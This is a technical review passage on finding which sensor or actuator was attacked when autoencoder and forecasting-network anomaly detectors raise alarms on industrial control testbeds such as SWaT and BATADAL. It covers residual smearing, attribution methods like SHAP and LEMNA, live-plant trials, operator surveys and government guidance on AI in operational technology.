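Explicit physical relations can help detect attacks. Nijsse and colleagues used regression on normal data to find equations that predict the change in a tank's level over 5 seconds from the metered flows. The equation for level sensor LIT301 exposed the attack on that sensor, because the recorded level was falling while the flows were filling the tank. However, five relations of this and similar kinds detected only 12 of the 35 attacks the team counted in SWaT, and nine relations detected 20. Each relation also needs a tolerance for normal noise, and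 deviations within that tolerance go undetected.

Published tests give different results for how well an attacker can avoid detection, and the answer depends on how many of the readings the attacker controls.

If a fouled probe and a slowly falsified sensor produce the same data in the historian, no threshold, fixed or moving, can tell them apart, even when the attacker is not trying to evade the detector. An operator would have to compare the reading with something outside the historian, such as a laboratory sample or a manual measurement of the tank.

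## Does the error point to the attacked sensor?

An operator who receives an alarm needs to know which sensor or actuator caused it, a problem called attribution. An autoencoder produces a residual for every signal, so an obvious approach is to inspect the signal with the largest residual first. Kravchik and Shabtai already compute the largest normalised residual to decide whether to raise an alarm, so the ranking takes almost no extra work. They report every signal whose residual exceeds the threshold.

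### The early evidence

Their results for the autoencoder on BATADAL were encouraging. The table lists the signals with the strongest errors in each test attack.

| Attack | What the attackers changed | Signals with the strongest errors | Attacked component among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | control thresholds for tank T3 | levels of T3 and T7 | yes |
| 9 | reported level of T2 | level of T2, two pressures | yes |
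| 10 and 11 | switched on pump PU3 | level of T1, flow of pump PU2, one pressure | no |
| 12 | reported level of T2 | three pressures | no |
| 13 | control thresholds for T7 | level of T7, two pressures | yes |
| 14 | T4 level signal | level of T4, one pressure | yes |

The autoencoder's list included the attacked component in four of the seven attacks, while the convolutional network's list never did. In the other three attacks, the autoencoder's largest errors were in nearby equipment, which would still have led an operator to roughly the right part of the system.

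The often-cited results for the first stage of SWaT come from a convolutional network, not an autoencoder. Its list of suspect signals included an attacked signal in eight of ten attacks. But the lists averaged 2.6 signals, all from five devices around the first tank, and random lists of the same lengths drawn from those devices would include an attacked signal in between five and six of the ten attacks. The list contained only the attacked signal in just one attack.

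### How the disturbance spreads

In the first SWaT attack, the attackers opened valve MV101 to overfill a tank. The inflow and water level also became abnormal, and Kravchik and Shabtai's method reported all three without separating cause from effect. Controllers can also spread anomalies by reacting to false readings. If an attacker falsifies a level, the PLC may start a pump, making the pump and its flow behave unusually even though nobody tampered with them. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026), which traces anomalies through a graph of linked components, describes a SWaT anomaly that had affected sensors and actuators in several stages by the time the tank overflowed.

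The order of events could help separate cause from effect, but historian data is often sampled too slowly to preserve it. A PLC reads its inputs and updates its outputs within milliseconds, so an attack and the controller's response can appear in the same row. Kravchik and Shabtai conclude that historian data alone is not generally enough to identify the root cause, and suggest adding network data. Their argument is strongest for BATADAL's hourly records. SWaT's one-second records preserve the order of many physical effects, because a tank there takes minutes to fill.

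### How the error spreads inside the network

Even if the plant did not react to the attack, the largest residual could belong to a signal that was not attacked. An autoencoder calculates every rebuilt reading from a shared code, so one false input can change all the outputs. Engineers who monitor plants with PCA call this smearing. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) notes that even when only one sensor is faulty, it may not contribute the most to the error.

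Suppose three signals always move together in the ratio 6 to 3 to 2, and a linear autoencoder compresses them to one number. The true readings are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and an attacker raises the first to 0.79.

| Signal | Recorded | Rebuilt | Residual | Squared error removed by correcting this signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (attacked) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.064 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.040 |
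| Third | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.016 |

The second signal has the largest residual even though its reading is correct. The false value raised the code, which made the network reconstruct the other two signals too high. If the three signals had moved by equal amounts, the attacked one would have had the largest residual, so smearing doesn't always change the ranking.

The last column contains a better measure, the reconstruction-based contribution. For each signal, it is the largest reduction in the total squared error that changing that signal alone could achieve. In a linear network with principal directions $V$, it equals

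$$c_j=\frac{(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2}{1-\sum_{l=1}^{k}V_{jl}^2}.$$

The denominator is the share of a squared change in signal *j* that remains as error. If only one sensor is wrong and the network would otherwise reconstruct every signal perfectly, no other signal can have a larger contribution than the faulty one. Another signal can tie with it, as happens when two sensors measure the same tank and disagree. The guarantee no longer holds once the controllers have responded, because several signals are then abnormal.

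Smearing occurs in nonlinear autoencoders too. *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019) trained autoencoders on engine data and found that a worn compressor also produced errors in the signals of unrelated subsystems. When the inputs included estimates of component condition from a physical model of the engine, only the compressor's efficiency stood out.

### A test with 156 manipulations

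In 2024, Fung and colleagues ran a much larger test of attribution. They used 43 manipulations from 32 SWaT attacks and 24 from 15 WADI attacks, counting each signal separately when an attack changed several. They added 89 from a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, in which they shifted one sensor or actuator at a time by two, three or five standard deviations.

None of their five detectors is an undercomplete autoencoder. Three are neural networks that predict the next reading of every signal from the previous 50: a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU, which is a simpler relative of the LSTM. The other two treat each signal separately. A linear autoregressive model predicts a signal from its own recent values, and PASAD measures how far a signal's recent behavior departs from its normal pattern.

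For each attack, the signals were ranked by their error at the first alarm. For each detector, the table covers only the manipulations it detected.

| Detector | Detected | Attacked signal ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
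| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Autoregressive model | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |

An operator who checked only the top-ranked signal would have found the attacked one at most 39% of the time. An operator who checked the top ten would still have missed it at least 28% of the time. The two detectors that model signals separately did worst, probably because they cannot account for one signal's normal response to a change in another.

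The average rank is the attacked signal's place in the list divided by the number of signals, averaged over all *M* detected manipulations:

$$\text{AvgRank}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{rank}_m}{n_m}.$$

Lower values are better, and a random order would give about 0.5. The GRU's 0.141 corresponds to seventh place among SWaT's 51 signals. On average, the GRU ranks the attacked signal higher than the convolutional network does. The convolutional network puts that signal first more often, but ranks it further down when it misses. The GRU also detected fewer manipulations, and those may have been easier to locate.

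The exact percentages do not apply to autoencoders, but the main causes of failure probably do. Controllers respond to an attack the same way whichever detector is running, and the historian records the same data. Smearing may be worse in an autoencoder, because the first false reading immediately distorts its reconstruction of other signals, while a forecasting network still predicts that moment from genuine readings.

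### Timing and SWaT attack 10

Fung and colleagues also tried three methods that estimate how much each input contributes to a network's error. A saliency map multiplies each input by the rate at which the error changes as that input changes. SHAP and LEMNA alter the inputs many times and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs. In an artificial test where a single altered input was the only source of error, these methods identified that input much better than ranking them by error did. For the convolutional network on SWaT, the altered signal ranked 16th on average by error, but third or fourth with the other methods. But on the actual manipulations, ranking by error was better for all three neural networks.

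SWaT attack 10 illustrates one reason for this. This is the attack on the chemical sensor AIT504 that the GRU detected only after more than 100 seconds. In the meantime, the false value had made the plant shut down its reverse-osmosis stage. Fung and colleagues compare three times at which an engineer could calculate the attribution:

- At the start of the attack, the 50 readings that the network uses as input are all normal, so they contain no trace of the false value.
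- About 50 seconds later, the input covers exactly the first 50 seconds of the attack, before most of the side effects.
- At the alarm, many signals have moved because of the shutdown, and AIT504 is only one of them.

The middle time is the most promising, but choosing it requires knowing when the attack began, and alarms rarely occur then. The convolutional network detected half of the manipulations within the first 50 readings and most of the rest after more than 100. The table shows its average ranks.

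| First alarm, in readings after the start | Manipulations | Error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50–99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

Ranking by error worked best when the alarm came late, so attack 10 is not typical of that method. Some early alarms may have had little to do with the new attack, because a plant can still be recovering from the previous attack, and any threshold crossing within the labelled period counted as a detection. The middle row covers only ten manipulations, so its figures are uncertain.

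When Fung and colleagues used an input that began exactly with the attack, LEMNA's average rank for the convolutional network improved from 0.246 to 0.112, while ranking by error improved only from 0.187 to 0.164. On attacks the detector had missed, LEMNA did about as well, with an average rank of 0.106, but ranking by error worsened to 0.334. An engineer investigating an incident afterwards could therefore try several possible start times on the historian's records. The input of an autoencoder that uses 30 seconds of SWaT readings would fill with attack data somewhat sooner, but a late alarm would cause similar difficulties.

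### Sensors, pumps and valves

Ranking by error works much better for sensors than for actuators. These are the average ranks across the three neural networks, using inputs that started when the attack did.

| Attacked signal | Ranking by error | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.152–0.162 | 0.084–0.085 |
| Actuator with continuous values | 0.306–0.385 | 0.034 |
| Actuator with discrete states, such as on/off | 0.330–0.361 | 0.248–0.291 |

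A falsified sensor often reports an unusual value, but a pump that an attacker has switched on reports "on", which is an ordinary state. The resulting flow or level may be unusual instead. This may be why Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder missed pump PU3 in both BATADAL attacks that switched it on. The other methods also have trouble with discrete states. Fung and colleagues attribute this to treating "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale, and suggest modelling sensors and actuators differently.

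Small manipulations were harder to locate than large ones, and attackers can make the attacked sensor harder to identify by changing its reading gradually. In five simulated cases, replacing a sudden change with a gradual one of the same final size increased the convolutional network's average time to alarm from 200 to 1,232 seconds. The attacked sensor's average rank by reconstruction error worsened from 0.075 to 0.147. Its average rank by LEMNA worsened from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than a random order.

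### Combining the methods

Because the methods fail on different attacks, Fung and colleagues combined them. For each signal they normalise the error *e*, the saliency score *s* and the LEMNA score *l*, and calculate

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}e+s+l & \text{for a sensor}\\ e+\beta(s+l) & \text{for an actuator.}\end{cases}$$

A β above 1 gives the error less relative weight for actuators, where it is least reliable. The combination had a lower average rank than any single method at most of the times tested, and it worked best with β = 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. These settings were chosen on the same attacks used for the evaluation, so the gain could be smaller in another plant. The combined list is still imperfect, although the operators surveyed thought it could be moderately useful.

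*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) uses much of the same setup with an LSTM forecasting network. Its method also estimates how pairs of signals jointly affect the network's output. Over all detected SWaT attacks, the method ranked an attacked signal first in under 7% of cases, about the same as SHAP and LEMNA. On WADI attacks that changed a single signal, SHAP ranked that signal first in 71% of cases and the paper's method did in 53% to 56%. A good attribution result on one plant is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

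### Recent tests on autoencoders

The most direct recent evidence comes from Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, who included an autoencoder among five detectors on SWaT. Their method is close in spirit to the reconstruction-based contribution. To test one sensor, it searches the normal record for three periods in which the other sensors behaved much as they do now. It then replaces the suspect sensor's readings with those from each period and measures how far the anomaly score falls:

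$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{W'}\left[f(W)-f(W\text{ with signal }j\text{ taken from }W')\right].$$

Here *W* is the current window of 50 readings, *W′* is one of the three normal windows, and *f* is the detector's score. If the score falls sharply, the replaced readings probably caused much of the alarm. Choosing similar periods matters because a level from a random normal day might contradict the current flows and raise the error by itself.

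When Mishra and colleagues applied their method to the autoencoder, its top three signals included 42.5% of the attacked ones on average, compared with 33.2% for the best competing method and 9.7% for a version of SHAP. Their method reached between 49% and 56% with the other four detectors, so the autoencoder was the hardest to explain. With a variational autoencoder, the top three included every attacked signal in 17 of 36 attacks and none in 14. They did not report results for simply ranking signals by residual, so it is unclear how much their method improves on that. Explaining one window took about 22 seconds, which is short enough for an investigation after an alarm.

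Ranking signals by residual can also help locate faults. Holly, Heel and colleagues (2022), in *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems*, ranked the signals of a commercial refrigeration system by their share of the reconstruction error. In two anomalous samples, the same sensor had the largest share, 49% in one and 32% in the other. They then used a table written by three maintenance experts to link sensors to components and types of failure. This approach allows for several abnormal signals and directs the technician to a component instead of a single sensor. But the data contained no confirmed root causes, so consistent results do not prove that the location was right.

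Physical equations can narrow the search further. In every session with Claude Opus 5.5, whenever *PIA* detected a BATADAL test attack, the equation behind the detection involved the attacked component.

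## Reports from operators and running plants

Almost every result so far comes from recorded data, which researchers can replay and in which the attacks are already labeled. Operators of a working plant have neither advantage. The little evidence on daily use comes from trials on a running testbed and studies of people who handle alarms at work. Government agencies have also published guidance that shows what they expect of a detector, but it doesn't assess whether any detector meets those expectations.

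### Detectors on the running SWaT testbed

SWaT is a physical plant as well as a data set. It purifies about 5 gallons (19 litres) of water a minute, and researchers can connect a detector to its live data. Ahmed, Raman and Mathur, who work at the university that runs SWaT, did this and described the problems they met in *Challenges in Machine Learning based approaches for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2020). They note that researchers rarely test detectors on a live plant.

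One problem was that readings arrived at irregular intervals because the load on the server that distributed the plant data varied. The trained detectors did not perform as expected. An autoencoder that takes sequences of readings has the same weakness. If it trained on readings 5 seconds apart and they now arrive every 10 seconds, a tank filling at its normal speed appears to fill twice as fast. A persistence window with *w* = 12 also grows from one minute to two. Tests on the public SWaT record cannot reveal this weakness, because that record has one row per second. An engineer could reduce the problem by using the time stamps to interpolate readings at regular intervals.

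Changes in the incoming water caused another problem. Ahmed and colleagues modelled a pH sensor using data in which the pH stayed between roughly 8.3 and 8.5, and the model's estimates followed the readings closely. On the live plant, the residuals had a radically different distribution, mainly because the pH of the incoming water was now in a different range. This was a control-engineering model rather than an autoencoder, but an autoencoder's inputs would shift in the same way. If the training range of 8.3 to 8.5 is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a harmless pH of 8.7 becomes 2.0, far outside the range the network was trained on.

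Operators also change plants on purpose, for example by moving a tank's set points to save power or meet a change in demand. Ahmed and colleagues write that such changes make the existing model useless. An intruder can also alter a set point, and whoever investigates the alarm cannot tell from the sensor data alone who made the change, so they need a log of authorised changes.

The paper also mentions live tests of autoencoders in three layouts: a separate network for each of SWaT's six stages, three networks that each covered three neighbouring stages, and a single network for the whole plant. It names the single network as the best, but the reason it gives, that each network captures the relations within its own stage with less computation, fits the separate networks instead. The paper does not report how long the tests ran or how many alarms were false, so the tests do not settle which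 layout to use.

No later publication appears to report these figures for an undercomplete autoencoder on a live plant. This is the largest gap in the evidence, and it is fairly easy to fill, because a detector can run for months with its alarms hidden from the operators while an engineer counts them.

Ahmed and colleagues believe that a detector for a city-scale plant should detect at least 99% of anomalies and raise less than one false alarm in six months, though they say that no figures are widely accepted. By waiting longer before each alarm, *DAICS* reduced its false alarms on SWaT to 0.95 an hour at best, which would come to about 4,200 in six months.

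It would take a long time to show that a detector meets this standard. If false alarms occur at random, once every six months on average, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 18 months. A trial would have to run for about that long without a false alarm to give good evidence of a lower rate, and SWaT's record of normal operation lasts seven days. Showing a detection rate of 99% with the same confidence would take about 300 staged attacks without a miss, and SWaT has 36.

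Operators cannot stage hundreds of attacks on a working plant, so Ahmed and colleagues recommend altering a copy of the live data and feeding it to the detector before the detector goes into service. This puts nobody at risk and uses the plant's current noise and water quality. However, the real controllers never receive the altered values, so the copy lacks the pump starts and level changes that a real attack would cause. The test is therefore most informative about the first moments of an attack, before the plant responds.

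### What practitioners say about alarms

Alongside their 2024 tests of attribution, Fung and colleagues surveyed seven practitioners from fields such as electricity, manufacturing and unmanned vehicles. Most worked in security or engineering. Judging by job title, only one, an operator supervisor, appeared to run a system day to day.

Three of the seven practitioners complained about excessive false alarms, which sent operators on "wild goose chases". Two said that alarms came with too little data and context to trace the cause. All seven had used rule-based detectors and only four had used machine learning, so these complaints are not specific to learned detectors. They suggest that practitioners who had lost time to earlier systems would judge an autoencoder's alarms against that experience.

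Fung and colleagues then asked respondents how useful a ranked list of suspect signals would be during an attack. Respondents saw a sample list for a SWaT attack, with each signal's value and attribution score, and rated it from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The researchers varied the list's length and its error rate, the share of attacks in which the list leaves out the attacked signal. The table gives the average ratings, with the error rates in brackets.

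| Signals shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

Respondents rated the lists with high error rates between "not at all useful" and "slightly useful". Those error rates roughly match what an LSTM forecasting network achieved on SWaT when its signals were ranked by error, which is also the easiest ranking to get from an autoencoder. The medium rates roughly match the best combination of attribution methods, and no method in the study achieved the low rates.

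Fung and colleagues conclude that operators prefer lists of 10 to 20 signals, but the ratings support this only because longer lists omit the attacked signal less often. At the same 10% error rate, a list of five signals scored 4.14 and a list of twenty scored 3.14, so respondents apparently disliked length itself. A list of all 34 signals in the sample, which can never omit the attacked one, scored 2.43, even though its first twenty rows would match the twenty-signal list.

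These averages are rough because they come from only seven people. If one person changes a rating by one point, the average moves by 0.14, so the difference between 2.86 and 3.14 amounts to two points in total. No one had used the lists in a real incident. In the written comments, two respondents generally wanted more information, one wanted less, and two doubted that operators or their organisations would trust a model with a high error rate. Another preferred at most ten sensors with very few errors, depending on how much work it takes to test each suspected sensor.

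The same group later interviewed 18 practitioners to find out why plants seldom use AI to detect attacks. *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) reports that practitioners often struggle with tasks other than detection, such as diagnosing an alarm. They also coordinate the response and analyse past data to improve the alarm rules. A detector with a higher F1 would help little with these tasks if its alarms were no easier to explain, and the signal with the largest residual is often not the one under attack.

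The interviews also identified limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology as barriers. *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, a poster on the project by Fung, Zeng and Bauer, adds regulatory requirements to these barriers. Limited data collection particularly affects autoencoders, which need a long record of many signals, and a better network cannot make up for readings that nobody stored. Fung and colleagues recommend building trust through interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model works. Pilots could also provide the missing counts of false alarms, if the plants agreed to publish them.

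Eighteen interviews are enough to discover barriers but not to measure how common each one is. According to the poster, the participants included vendors and consultants as well as engineers, so some of the views come from people who don't run plants.

### From research detectors to deployment

Researchers are partly responsible for the small number of deployments. In the RWTH Aachen University dissertation *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, Wolsing (2026) finds that they have given little thought to how a plant should select and deploy a detector. This is one of five problems Wolsing draws from the systematic review in which Lamberts and colleagues examined 609 papers. The other four are that researchers work in separate groups for each industry, rarely carry a method from one industry to another, use evaluations that capture only part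 of what a detector can do, and favour complex methods without much justification.

Two control systems are rarely identical, so it matters whether a detector built for one can be used on another. The design of an autoencoder transfers easily because it can train on any table of readings, but someone has to retrain the weights, reset the threshold and choose the signals again at every plant. Wolsing and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data needed and the difficulty of finding good settings might be one reason plants deploy so few detectors. This is a plausible guess, and the interviews add other reasons that benchmarks would not show.

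The dissertation proposes using software to translate the protocols of different plants into a common data format, so that the same detector can run on all of them. It also recommends simpler detectors and combinations of several. In its experiments, combining detectors improved detection and reduced false alarms. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), also from Aachen, are less optimistic about combinations in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*. They argue that each detector needs its own training data and tuning, and that it is unclear how to merge the alarms sensibly. The same objection applies to Kravchik and Shabtai's suggestion of running an autoencoder beside a convolutional network.

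According to Wolsing, an attack often begins with reconnaissance and entry, continues with movement through the network, and only then changes the physical process. An autoencoder trained on sensor readings can detect only this last stage, when there may be little time left to prevent damage. Network monitoring can detect an intruder earlier, which is a good reason to use it as well.

Lenz and colleagues therefore tried to cover the network and the process with a single model. None of their detectors was an autoencoder, but some of their difficulties apply more widely. They first used process mining, which learns the usual order of events. It requires discrete labels, so they compared three ways of sorting continuous readings, such as tank levels, into bins. Bins with equal numbers of readings gave the highest accuracy, 0.77, and the highest precision, 0.71, but the detector hardly ever raised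 an alarm and its recall rounded to 0.00. Another method, k-means clustering, had a recall of 0.16 and a precision of only 0.24. An operator with no labelled attacks could not have made this comparison.

They then tried using a large language model as the detector, hoping to avoid manual settings. Monitoring all of SWaT at once required more than their 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. When they monitored one stage at a time, the model raised alarms almost constantly for every stage except the fifth, whose readings vary relatively little, and nobody could tell why it had raised them. That set-up performed poorly, but this is weak evidence about language models in general. In *PIA*, the equations that a language model wrote detected most of the attack time on BATADAL.

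Their last experiment tested wireless links, which plants increasingly use, by measuring the time between successive packets in a simulated control system. When they replaced the wired connection with a disturbed wireless one, the average on one link stayed at about 46 milliseconds, but the standard deviation rose from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. On another link, the standard deviation rose from 0.02 to 0.67 milliseconds. This could cause false alarms in a detector that relies on packet timing. Delays of a millisecond or two would hardly affect an autoencoder that receives a reading every few seconds, so lost or late readings, like those on the SWaT testbed, are a greater concern.

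The choice of method also affects how well operators understand the alarms. In *GeCos Replacing Experts*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues write that heavy use of machine learning makes alarms hard to interpret, while systems built on detailed expert knowledge are impractical to deploy. An autoencoder is easy to train without such knowledge, so the main difficulty is interpreting its alarms.

### Official guidance

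The most relevant guidance is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ACSC). Seven other agencies from six countries took part. The guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning in general, including anomaly detection. Companies that sell monitoring products, such as Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it.

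Before buying or building an AI system, an operator should check whether an established technology already meets the need. For attack detection, this is a reason to try range checks and PCA before an autoencoder.

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that people are responsible for safety and advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. An autoencoder that only raises alarms fits this advice. One that closed a valve by itself would need much stronger safeguards, because a false alarm could directly interrupt the plant's operation. The agencies also recommend training staff to check AI outputs by other means, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

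The guidance treats false alarms as a safety risk as well as a nuisance, because they can cause needless shutdowns, distract operators and lead to further human error. It says operators should know how often a system gives false positives and false negatives, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. Autoencoders do worst on that comparison because attacks are so rare. In a fictional example about generator maintenance, the agencies require erroneous alarms to be rare and to come with enough context to act on, but they give no number, so each operator has to decide what "rare" means.

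Operators should set performance limits below which the plant returns to systems without AI, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff also need to keep the skills to work without it. If the AI is a detector that only raises alarms, fallback is technically simple because operators can switch it off without affecting the controllers or ordinary limit alarms.

Operators can count false alarms, but an attack that the detector misses may go unnoticed, so a detector that raises too few alarms can stay in service for years. Regularly testing the detector on altered copies of live data would reveal at least some of these failures.
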